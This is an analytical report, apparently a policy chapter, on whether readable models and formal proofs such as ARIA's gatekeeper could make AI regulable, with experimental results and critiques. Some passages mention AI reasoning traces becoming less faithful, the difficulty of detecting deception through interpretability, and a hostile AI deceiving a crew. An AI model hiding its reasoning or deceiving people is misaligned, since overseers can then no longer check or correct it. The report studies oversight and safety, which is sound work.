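A readable model makes people safer only if reading it leads someone to make better decisions. The best-known experiments on this predate today's chatbots and used a small pricing formula, but they are still useful evidence of how people react when they can see a model's workings. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

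Participants estimated the prices of flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a model. In the main design, some saw a model with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) and others saw one with eight. Half of each group also saw the formula, which in the simpler model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers chose flats for which the two models almost always gave the same price, so differences in people's answers came from how the model was presented.

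As expected, people who saw the simple formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats they did not follow its predictions more closely than other participants did, even though they would have done better on average by copying the model's price than by adjusting it.

To test whether people caught mistakes, the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula greatly overpriced. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The exception was the experiment where participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout, so in the last experiment they warned some participants that the flat was unusual. Among those who were warned, people who could see the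 formula corrected the error about as much as people who could not.

These results don't show that transparency is harmful in general. The participants were not estate agents, and a one-line warning removed the disadvantage. The formula also helped the researchers identify which flat the model would misprice, because it showed how much each bathroom added to the estimate. An inspector with a week to look for faults may therefore gain more from a readable model than a clerk with a minute to approve its answer. A law requiring readable models to help clerks would need evidence of how clerks perform with them.

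### The cost of using approved concepts

Insurers have a legal reason to want readable models, since their staff must decide liability on permitted grounds, such as running a red light, and not on a driver's nationality. Eoin Kenny and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to build such a model in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability* (2024). They started with BERT, an older language model that people use to classify text rather than write it, and had it decide from descriptions of car accidents whether the insured driver was liable, partly liable or not liable.

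A domain expert chose eight concepts, such as "the insured driver is liable" and "the other driver took no defensive action". Two outside firms marked passages expressing these concepts in 2,000 accident statements. The model averages the marked examples of each concept, compares every sentence of a new statement with these averages and keeps the best match for each concept. It then adds up the matches, multiplying each by a weight. An expert has fixed whether each weight is positive or negative, so evidence that the insured driver was at fault can only raise the score for "liable".

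On the insurance data, accuracy fell from 68.68% for the ordinary model to 60.75%. On a public set of beer reviews, it fell from 84.16% to 77.41%. The average drop was 7.34 percentage points.

The size of the loss depended on how strictly the model had to stick to the concepts. A version that read each sentence in context scored 66.28% on the insurance data, but it matched sentences to the right concept only about 20% of the time, compared with 46% for the stricter version. Another version kept a similar structure but learned its own concepts, and it scored 69.01%, slightly better than the ordinary model. So the readable structure itself did not hurt performance on this task, and the loss came from making the model use concepts that people had approved. Even the stricter version would often have given an adjuster the wrong reason. People found the concepts hard too, and the two firms agreed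 on only about 61% of them.

Kenny and Shah also ran a pilot with eight professional adjusters, who each judged four statements with the model's help and four without. With help, they took an average of 110 seconds instead of 123, though three of the eight were slower. Their confidence barely changed, from 6.4 to 6.5 out of 7. They made one mistake in total, on a statement they judged with the model's help. The pilot compared using the model with using no AI at all, so it can't show whether adjusters work better with a readable model than with an opaque one. It also can't show whether they would catch the model's mistakes, because they hardly ever needed to correct anything.

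### Networks with most connections removed

Rudin's kind of readability, in which people can follow the whole calculation, is much harder to achieve in a model that writes text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI came closest in November 2025, with small models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each neuron had few connections for a person to trace.

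The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while still getting correct answers. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks needed only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another records whether it was single or double, and a later part of the network copies that record to the end of the text.

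Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close only one bracket when it needed two. When they tested this, the model failed as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

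This is good evidence that readability can help with safety, because the researchers found a fault by reading the mechanism rather than by trying inputs until something broke. But the fault was only a missing bracket, and the method was slow. Each of the three circuits the team explained in detail took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team had chosen them because they looked simple.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, a training run that would normally cost $100 million would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Gao and colleagues expect efficiency to improve somewhat but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They suggest using sparse models to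 study patterns that larger models may share. Another option they suggest is to train a sparse counterpart to an ordinary model on one narrow subject, such as deception, which might support a safety case.

Later work has extended the idea without removing the limit on size. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the surviving weights one at a time, which they can't do in ordinary models. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a different design with a smaller penalty, but its developers have tested it only at the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

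### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has made a much larger one by accepting a weaker kind of readability. The model, released in February 2026, has about 8 billion parameters, and the company's *Steerling-8B* (2026) calls it the first inherently interpretable language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), by Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, Julius Adebayo and colleagues, gave a full account in August.

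Before the model chooses a word, most of the information passes through a layer of concepts. The company named some of these concepts before training, and the model learned the others. The score of each candidate word is the sum of contributions from up to 32 named concepts and up to 128 unnamed ones, plus a remainder that bypasses the layer, so a user can see exactly how much each concept added. By the company's own measure, the concepts account for about 89% of the output in the version that follows instructions. However, people still have to work out what the unnamed concepts mean. The sum also doesn't show why the network activated a concept, because that calculation takes place in an ordinary neural network with billions of weights.

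The company compared the model with open models of similar size, with these average scores in per cent:

| Model | Base version, seven tests | Instruction-following version, six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B performs roughly as well as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and far worse than the frontier models of 2026. Readability may not be the main reason, because the other models had between 2 and 16 times as much computing power for training. Ismail and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training small models with and without the concept layer on the same data. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow as they increased computing power about a thousandfold. If this continues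 at larger sizes, this kind of readability would reduce performance far less than sparse weights do. Extrapolating from the small models gave an expected error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, slightly below the actual 2.72, and a frontier model would require a much longer extrapolation.

An outside test was less encouraging. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B 400 descriptions of patients and asked which needed urgent care. It recognised 51 of the 144 dangerous cases. The researchers then tested whether changing the values of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of danger would correct the mistakes. They used 132 dangerous cases that a doctor had written, of which the model had originally missed 85 and caught 47. Their best setting fixed 17 of the missed cases but made the model miss 25 that it had caught. Changing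 random concepts fixed 26 and caused 29 new misses, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

Nearly all the concept values were close to zero, and the values of the relevant concepts hardly differed between the cases the model caught and those it missed. Basu and colleagues infer that the model probably carried the important information outside the named concepts. They tested only one task, and their scoring program looked for certain keywords, so it may have missed some good answers. The named concepts mostly describe the topic of a text. A label such as "chest pain" may help a user trace where an answer came from, but it doesn't show how the model assessed the danger. A list of topics would be even less useful for detecting an intention to deceive.

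Training a model for another purpose can also make its labels less useful by weakening the separation between named and unnamed concepts. Guide Labs' measure of this overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when it trained the model to follow instructions. With more overlap, unnamed concepts may carry more of the information that a reader expects to find under a name.

### Reasoning written out in words

Written reasoning, the most widely used readable feature of language models, came about without any safety mandate. Developers found that models solved harder problems when they wrote out intermediate steps, and the text also gave people something to check. The model uses its earlier steps to produce later ones, so the text is more than an explanation added afterwards. But the model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer. In late 2026, official and company studies found that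 written reasoning was becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. A rule that only required developers to provide this text would not have prevented that.

### What a mandate would cost and what it would have to show

Rudin proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate an interpretable alternative was. Both regulate design, but they require much less work from a regulator than a general ranking, because officials need only compare two models on one task. For predicting rearrest in Broward County, the evidence already existed in 2019. A court official could have tested the three rules and COMPAS on the same defendants, and the law would have pressed the company to justify its product.

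The same rule would do almost nothing to frontier language models, because no readable model performs as well. A legislature could instead require every language model to be readable even if it performed worse, but the effect would depend on how the law defined "readable." If the law required circuits that people could trace from beginning to end, developers would be limited to very small models or would need hundreds of times more computing power. If it required only a layer of named concepts, developers could comply at a much lower cost, but the evidence from Steerling-8B gives little reason to think that users could correct dangerous mistakes. A broad mandate in 2019 would have stopped the development of large language models before anyone knew how useful or dangerous they would be. Rudin warned at the time that too broad a mandate could discourage companies from building systems that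 benefit society.

The insurance results show how much safety a readable model has to provide to make up for lower accuracy. The ordinary model was wrong in 31.32% of cases and the readable one in 39.25%. Suppose that reviewers catch a share c of the ordinary model's mistakes and don't spoil any correct answers. The readable model leaves fewer mistakes only if reviewers catch more than

1 − (31.32 / 39.25) × (1 − c)

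of its mistakes. If they catch none of the ordinary model's mistakes, they have to catch more than 20% of the readable model's. If they catch 30% of the ordinary model's, they need to catch more than 44%. Nobody has measured these shares for the insurance models, and in the experiments with flats, people who saw the formula often corrected less. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. A regulator might accept more small errors in return for fewer decisions on illegal grounds, though that too would require evidence that readers notice such decisions.

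Basu and colleagues advise regulators to ask for evidence that people can detect and correct errors with an interpretability tool, rather than assume they can because of its design. To test this convincingly, researchers would need to plant the same faults in a readable model and an equally useful ordinary one. They would give inspectors equal time with each model, then count the faults found, the false alarms raised and the correct answers spoiled by attempted repairs. A government could pay for such a test on models the size of Steerling-8B. If inspectors did better with the readable model, officials would still need to repeat the test on larger models, because the faults that worry them most may appear only there.

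## Britain's programme for AI with mathematical guarantees

An inspector who can read a model still has to judge whether it is safe. A mathematical proof would settle that question for every case the specification covers, so a regulator could approve a system without understanding how it works inside. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's publicly funded agency for ambitious research, began a programme to find out whether such proofs could cover AI that acts in the physical world. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It supports research into one kind of design but doesn't require any company to adopt it.

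The programme's first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, wrote its founding plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). He promised to demonstrate, in at least one narrow field, an AI system that outperformed existing operations, coped better with disturbances and came with a numerical guarantee of safety. He wanted a field where full use of such a system would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains or planning clinical trials.

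### The gatekeeper

The theory behind the programme comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of the 17 co-authors is Yoshua Bengio, whose Scientist AI relies on a similar bound on the probability of harm. They propose to surround an AI system with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then tries to show that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In simplified notation, the guarantee is that

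P(the system violates S, starting from c, according to M) ≤ p, for every c in C,

where M is the world model, S the specification, C the set of starting conditions that the designers consider plausible, and p the highest risk they will accept. A test samples some starting conditions, while the guarantee covers all of them.

Dalrymple called the arrangement a "gatekeeper". People and AI models would write the world model and the specification together, and human experts would audit both. Another AI model would search for the proof. If it found one, the system could act within the limits that the proof covered. Otherwise, a simpler backup system would take over.

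People don't need to trust the AI that searches for the proof, because they can check the proof itself. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Proof checkers are small programs that experts can inspect line by line. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out that it doesn't matter if an AI invents nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

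Results described as guarantees vary widely in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which produces no numerical assurance, to level 10, which produces a proof short enough for people to read. A level 9 verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, assuming the world model is right. A level 7 verifier searches for failures and would cover every possible input if it ran forever, but nobody knows how much it has missed when it stops. They say strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Dalrymple nevertheless broadened the British programme to include level 7 verifiers, whose results would be of little use to an official with a fixed deadline.

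### A controller for the power grid

An example with invented numbers shows what such a proof would cover. Suppose a neural network controls large batteries on a national grid that runs at 50 hertz (Hz). When a power station fails, the other generators start to slow down, and the frequency falls at a rate of

50 × P / (2 × E) Hz per second,

where P is the lost power in gigawatts and E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines, in gigawatt-seconds. According to the world model, the largest possible loss is 1.2 gigawatts and the stored energy is 150 gigawatt-seconds, so the frequency falls by 0.2 Hz per second. The specification requires it to stay above 49.2 Hz. If the verifier proves that the controller always replaces the lost power within three seconds, the frequency can't fall below 49.4 Hz, and the system passes.

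Now suppose solar panels have replaced some of the spinning machines since engineers built the model, leaving only 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy. The frequency then falls by 0.3 Hz per second and reaches 49.1 Hz before the batteries have made up the loss. The proof contains no mistake, but one of its assumptions is now false. Dalrymple listed updating network models, for instance to include new rooftop solar panels, among the energy tasks the programme might take on.

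Engineers can guard against an incorrect model by making it less precise. They might assume only that the stored energy is at least 90 gigawatt-seconds. The proof would then hold for both grids, but the controller would have to replace the lost power within 2.4 seconds instead of three, which may require faster batteries or more of them. A cautious model is easier to get right, but it requires more equipment or reduces performance.

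The specification could also be wrong. A controller could keep the frequency up by cutting off a town with a hospital. To deal with such cases, Dalrymple suggested limiting the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The world model would then have to include patients, ventilators and the hospital's own generators. In an emergency where doing nothing would black out the whole country, the patients would be harmed anyway, so the rule would still let the controller cut off the hospital, even if it could cut off a steelworks instead.

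If the checker is small, the verifier is the part least likely to fail, but the proof may still not describe the machine in use. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular program for testing software, gives an example in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Proofs about a neural network are easier if the verifier treats the network's numbers as exact, but computers round those numbers, and he thinks this mismatch makes the conclusions irrelevant. The operator might also install an updated network and keep the certificate for the old one.

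Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof covering n steps will meet its specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the controller acts once a second and ε is one in 100,000. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is then at least 96% over an hour, but only 42% over a day. Renewing the proof every hour doesn't help by itself, because multiplying the 24 hourly probabilities gives the same 42%. The system also needs a monitor that detects when the grid stops behaving as the model predicts, and a backup that can take over in time.

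The backup also makes the proof much easier. Suppose it can restore the balance in one second, during which the frequency can fall by at most a third of a hertz. The verifier then only has to show at each check that the frequency will still be above about 49.53 Hz at the next one. It needs to prove very little about the neural network, because the backup's behaviour provides most of the guarantee. Engineers can use this arrangement wherever a system has a safe state to return to, but there may be no such state once someone has acted on a chatbot's bad medical advice.

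### Critics and defenders

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of the approach. His main target was a bolder statement of it, *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They wrote that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Dickson replied that a proof applies to symbols and that nobody has a complete set of rules connecting the symbols to the world.

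He illustrated the gap with the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They had no proof that the craft would land, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of past Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would have left about 80% of the risk.

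Omohundro answered that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, and don't need to prove things about whatever system they find. Chip designers already do something similar when they follow rules that keep a circuit's behaviour predictable. This is a good answer for chips, locks and firewalls, but a much weaker one when the specification concerns a human body, an election or an ecosystem, because nobody can redesign those to suit a proof.

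The two sides argued most about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted such machines to work only with a proof of safety. Dickson pointed out that the most advanced whole-cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, while a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Omohundro replied that he had meant for a safety board, not the machine, to decide which DNA is safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine could make only those.

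That is a much more modest claim, and engineers could probably prove it. But the board would have to make the hard judgement about biology, and the proof would only ensure that its list was followed. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed both versions: machines that cannot make certain pathogens, and an AI that checks whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit. Omohundro defends only the first in his reply.

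Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, suggested a way to attempt the second. An analyst could compare every protein that a virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus enter a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. This test would not require simulating the whole body, but it would reject some useful gene therapies and miss other dangers, such as a toxin that doesn't need to enter cells or a disease of wheat.

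Hatfield-Dodds raised a more general objection. He says that someone who proves an AI is safe according to a world model has "just moved" the problem "around a bit", because the developer now has to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that with theirs the assumptions are at least written down. Outsiders can then challenge an assumption, as they could challenge the figure for stored energy in the grid example. This is an advantage for a regulator, but only if someone can check the assumptions.

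They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must have a good model of the world, so a good enough model must be possible. But that model may be encoded in billions of weights that nobody can read. A guarantee also requires more knowledge than an attack, because its designers have to account for every route to disaster, while an attacker needs to understand only one well enough to use it.

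Another critic, a programmer who supports formal methods, took this point further. He can imagine proving that his own program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that it will never set off an unknown bug in someone else's old database server through a series of harmless-looking requests. The second proof would require him to describe everything on the internet that his program might damage.

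Specifications are hard to write even for simple objects. Hatfield-Dodds proposed a bet on whether experts could pick a formally verified lock. Before anyone could settle the terms, a commenter asked whether using a robot arm to take the key from the owner's pocket would count.

By early 2025 the two sides were closer than their titles suggest. Ammann agreed that formal guarantees were a poor fit for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for everything people might say in ordinary language. Hatfield-Dodds supported formal methods as one part of a wider effort. But he still objected that advocates cited well-understood, closed systems to argue that guarantees were feasible, and powerful general AI to argue that they were necessary. A regulator would face the same mismatch, because the strongest evidence that proof works comes from systems whose surroundings engineers can list,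 while the case for urgency rests largely on open-ended behaviour.

### From the first plan to version 2.0

Dalrymple also thought that governments and companies had no reason to cooperate on guaranteed AI, because they expected it to take 30 years and to yield about 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI. He was betting that a successful demonstration could change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, and that each might then find it worthwhile to use superhuman AI only inside gatekeepers, provided the others did the same.

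He divided the work into three parts, each meant to disprove a claim sceptics made. The last column shows what had happened to each part by May 2026.

| Sceptics' claim | Planned demonstration | State in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool with which experts in a field can write models and specifications | ARIA has expanded the work |
| Training AI to meet such a specification provably would be uncompetitive | A trained controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation | ARIA has cancelled this part |
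| Nobody would use the result | An organisation that runs such a system in practice | ARIA has dropped the next round for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity |

The first change came in late 2025, when ARIA was about to choose a team for the machine-learning work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed. Ammann later succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

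*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, moved the £18 million meant for machine learning to software tools that should let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together, while people audit the specifications and assumptions. The first applications would be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's favourite idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where many signals that once travelled along dedicated wires now go over the internet. Teams already working on physical systems could finish their first phase. One had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of it.

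The programme's leaders gave three reasons for the change. AI was improving faster than they had expected, so Dalrymple thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay a special team to develop. Ammann thought a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and chose to make society more resilient instead. ARIA also said that events had disproved its hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available. This mattered because a gatekeeper protects people only from the system behind it. If anyone can use an equally powerful model without a gatekeeper, a guarantee for the grid's controller won't stop an attack on the grid, but a verified firewall might.

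None of these reasons shows that the mathematics failed. ARIA did not build a guaranteed grid controller and find it unsafe or too slow. The first reason actually helps part of the plan, since more capable AI models should find more proofs. The other two count heavily against the political bet, because they suggest that people will not wait for guaranteed systems or limit powerful AI to them.

ARIA also did not show that the original design works. It cancelled the machine-learning work and the next round for physical systems, and with them the experiments that would have answered the second and third groups of sceptics. A successful verified firewall would not show whether a trained controller with a guarantee can compete with one that has none. ARIA's account comes entirely from people responsible for the programme, who had reason to present a retreat as an opportunity.

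Ammann, the programme's director, concedes in the new plan that finding an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". This is the programme's best-known example. She suggests the less direct approach of looking for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies the desired property. Dalrymple had already planned in 2024 to use certificates, so this is not a complete reversal.

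### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The move to software soon looked well timed. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with the formal-methods company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years. The best-known example, the proof of seL4, an operating system's small core, took 20 person-years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), the new proofs run to 180 million lines, too many for any person to review, so confidence in them depends on the program that checks them.

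The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on large numbers of unusual inputs. Each test program passes an input to part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee is that each of 239 test programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a minute fraction of them. Anthropic adds that Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and that in some cases Claude had to repair the code before it could complete the proof.

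The guarantee covers the compiled program, the version that a machine runs, so it doesn't depend on the source code having been translated correctly. But it assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux operating system, and most personal computers use other kinds of processor. The test programs do only one thing at a time, and they may not reach every function in a library. A library could also meet the specification while giving wrong answers, for example by turning every photograph upside down. An attacker may also exploit the physical properties of the hardware, which Dalrymple and colleagues note is how people have hacked formally verified systems.

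Even so, this is far more than Dickson expected so soon. He had predicted that AI would be a major help only once it reached superintelligence, if at all. A month before the library proofs, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) described how Claude, working largely by itself, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had been working together on such a proof since 2024.

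Dickson had granted, however, that AI would probably help with the proofs, and he thought the hardest part came earlier, in modelling the world and specifying harm. The successes of 2026 largely avoided that difficulty. Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, and the specification for the libraries was nearly ready-made because programmers had already written the tests and everyone agrees that a program should not crash. A regulator could not use either result to estimate how long it would take to specify safe conduct for a household robot.

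### Why neural networks are harder to verify

Programmers choose the steps in ordinary software, and a proof can often follow their reasoning. A neural network has no such reasoning written into it, so a verifier has to work from the arithmetic. A common method tracks the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose two neurons, u and v, both copy an input x between 0 and 1, and the network's output is u − v. The output is always zero, but a verifier that records only each neuron's range will calculate that it could be anywhere from −1 to 1. This overestimate grows from layer to layer until the verifier can no longer rule out any outputs of interest.

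A verifier can be exact if it accounts for every combination of neurons being on or off, because in a common type of network each combination reduces the calculation to a linear formula. With n neurons there may be 2ⁿ combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and other researchers at Stanford proved several properties of networks with 300 neurons each, designed to advise drones on avoiding collisions. One property was that, within a stated range of distances and speeds, a network never indicates that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For 300 neurons, 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so their program needed a way to prove these properties without checking most combinations individually.

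Verifiers have since handled much larger networks by proving narrower things. In 2022 the field's annual competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The programs had to prove that its answer for one particular picture would stay the same if certain pixels changed by no more than a set amount. Such a proof covers only slight variations on that picture. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times larger. Hatfield-Dodds said in 2024 that even a model with a few billion parameters was far too large for formal tools to verify usefully. Omohundro agreed that direct proofs were unlikely to be practical for such models, and gave this as a reason to verify a gatekeeper instead.

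Defining what a model must never do may be a bigger obstacle than the model's size. A collision-avoidance network receives a few measurements and picks from a short list of manoeuvres, so engineers can write down what it must never do. For a chatbot, they would have to define harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring a model never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to determine what the model believes, which interpretability researchers can't yet provide.

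The certificates that Ammann favours avoid some of the arithmetic. The classic kind, a Lyapunov function, works like a measure of energy that is zero when the system is at rest in a safe state and positive everywhere else. If it falls at every step, the system must settle down. For example, if a controller halves an error x at each step, x² falls to a quarter of its previous value, which proves that the error dies away. For complicated systems, an AI can learn a candidate function while a checker searches for states where the function doesn't fall, and any it finds become new training examples. This may extend proofs to larger controllers, but engineers must still supply an accurate model of the grid or the engine and define a safe state.

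### Proving the code and proving the AI

The library proofs concern code that Claude analysed and sometimes repaired, and they guarantee nothing about Claude itself. The two are easy to confuse because the same company describes both as AI safety work. Suppose an agent uses a verified library to open an invoice from a criminal. The library won't crash, and the criminal can't use a memory error to take over the computer, but the agent may still accept the invoice as genuine and pay it. Even if engineers proved that the software running the agent multiplies every weight correctly, the agent would still make the decision its training had led it to make.

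One way to close the gap is to keep the neural network out of the final product. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), the physicist Tegmark proposes that an AI should write an ordinary program together with a proof, and that people should then run the program without the AI. In late 2025, AI succeeded at such tasks 82% of the time in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark's team is applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

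Where it works, this gives a regulator something close to the original promise, because the code determines how the product behaves. But it requires a task that someone can state precisely and an ordinary program can do well. Encrypting a message meets both conditions, while recognising a pedestrian or summarising a patient's complaints meets neither at present. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will ever outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best.

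Verified code can also limit the damage from an AI whose own behaviour is unverified. Omohundro says he aims to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. There is some evidence that this can work. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. A hostile AI attacking such a system could not use the software flaws that verification rules out, but it could still deceive the crew.

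### What a rule would have required

In 2024 an official would have known that formal verification worked for small, important pieces of software and that nobody had a comparable guarantee for a neural network controlling a large physical system. The official would also have found that eminent researchers supported the new framework and had frankly listed its unsolved problems in their paper. Nobody could have learned from the evidence available then how quickly AI would begin to write proofs.

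If Parliament had responded by requiring a gatekeeper for any AI that controls critical infrastructure, grid operators could not have met the rule for a neural controller, and they might still be unable to. They would have kept their existing software, and the country would have lost any savings from a better controller. That loss may be acceptable if it avoids blackouts. A rule that also covered general-purpose models would have banned them unless officials had accepted one of the weaker guarantees. In that case, a developer could have complied by running a level 7 search for a while and reporting that the search had found little.

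By late 2026 a much narrower rule had become practical. A government could require proofs that certain widely used libraries in critical infrastructure cannot crash or corrupt memory. It would not need to decide which AI designs are safer, and it could accept proofs from any source because a checker can confirm them. Lawmakers who want to favour "provably safe AI", for instance by exempting it from other rules, would have to specify whether developers must prove something about the code or about the AI's behaviour.

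After Dalrymple lost faith in the machine-learning competition, ARIA abandoned it after only a few conversations. ARIA could act that quickly because no power company had installed a gatekeeper to comply with a law, and nobody had trained inspectors to approve one.

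## A proposal for lighter rules on passive, narrow or provably safe AI

ARIA only paid for research, but *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, proposed writing a preference for safer designs into law without having governments pick a winning design. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. He wanted very strict rules for systems that combine three properties, and lighter rules for any developer who could show that its system lacked one of them.

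### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The three properties are autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it handles) and intelligence (how well it performs them). AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, matches experts, but only at this task. A self-driving car acts independently but can only drive. GPT-4 can discuss almost anything, but Aguirre classifies it as neither expert-level nor autonomous.

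He sees the greatest danger in systems where all three properties are high. So far only people combine them, and a machine that did could replace workers and whole organisations instead of assisting them. He also thinks nobody could reliably control it. A system that lacks one of the properties still needs people to act on its advice if it is passive, take over where its task ends if it is narrow, or correct it if it is weak.

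The axes are a poor guide to the risk of misuse, and Aguirre suggests in a footnote that an expert virology model should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. He also concedes that progress on one axis tends to bring progress on the others. He writes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous.

### Exemptions and tiers

The first part of the plan, in Appendix C, covers who pays for harm. Under the usual American rule, a victim must prove the developer was at fault. Aguirre would treat creating or operating a highly general, capable and autonomous system as "abnormally dangerous", like transporting explosives. Liability would be strict, so the victim would not have to prove carelessness. It would also be joint and several, so each responsible party could owe the full compensation, and they would divide the cost among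 themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and courts could order dangerous work to stop.

A developer could return to ordinary liability through any of five exemptions, or "safe harbours". They cover AI that is

- small, meaning that its training and operation use at most a tenth of the computing power allowed by the caps described below,
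- weak, meaning roughly that it performs below expert level at its intended tasks,
- narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks that the developer designed and trained it for,
- passive, meaning that it can hardly act or carry out complicated tasks without direct human control, "even under modest modification", or
- guaranteed safe, through a proof or a risk analysis that shows negligible expected harm.

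For the first exemption, the developer only has to supply credible estimates of computing power. For the others, the developer writes a safety case, which an agency or an agency-accredited auditor accepts or rejects.

Appendix D adds permissions for training and deploying models, divided into five risk tiers (RT). It measures computing power in FLOP (single additions or multiplications).

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
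|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak on all three axes | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong on one axis | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong on two axes | Registration with the developer's national authority | A safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level, plus independent audits, with approval wherever people can use the model |
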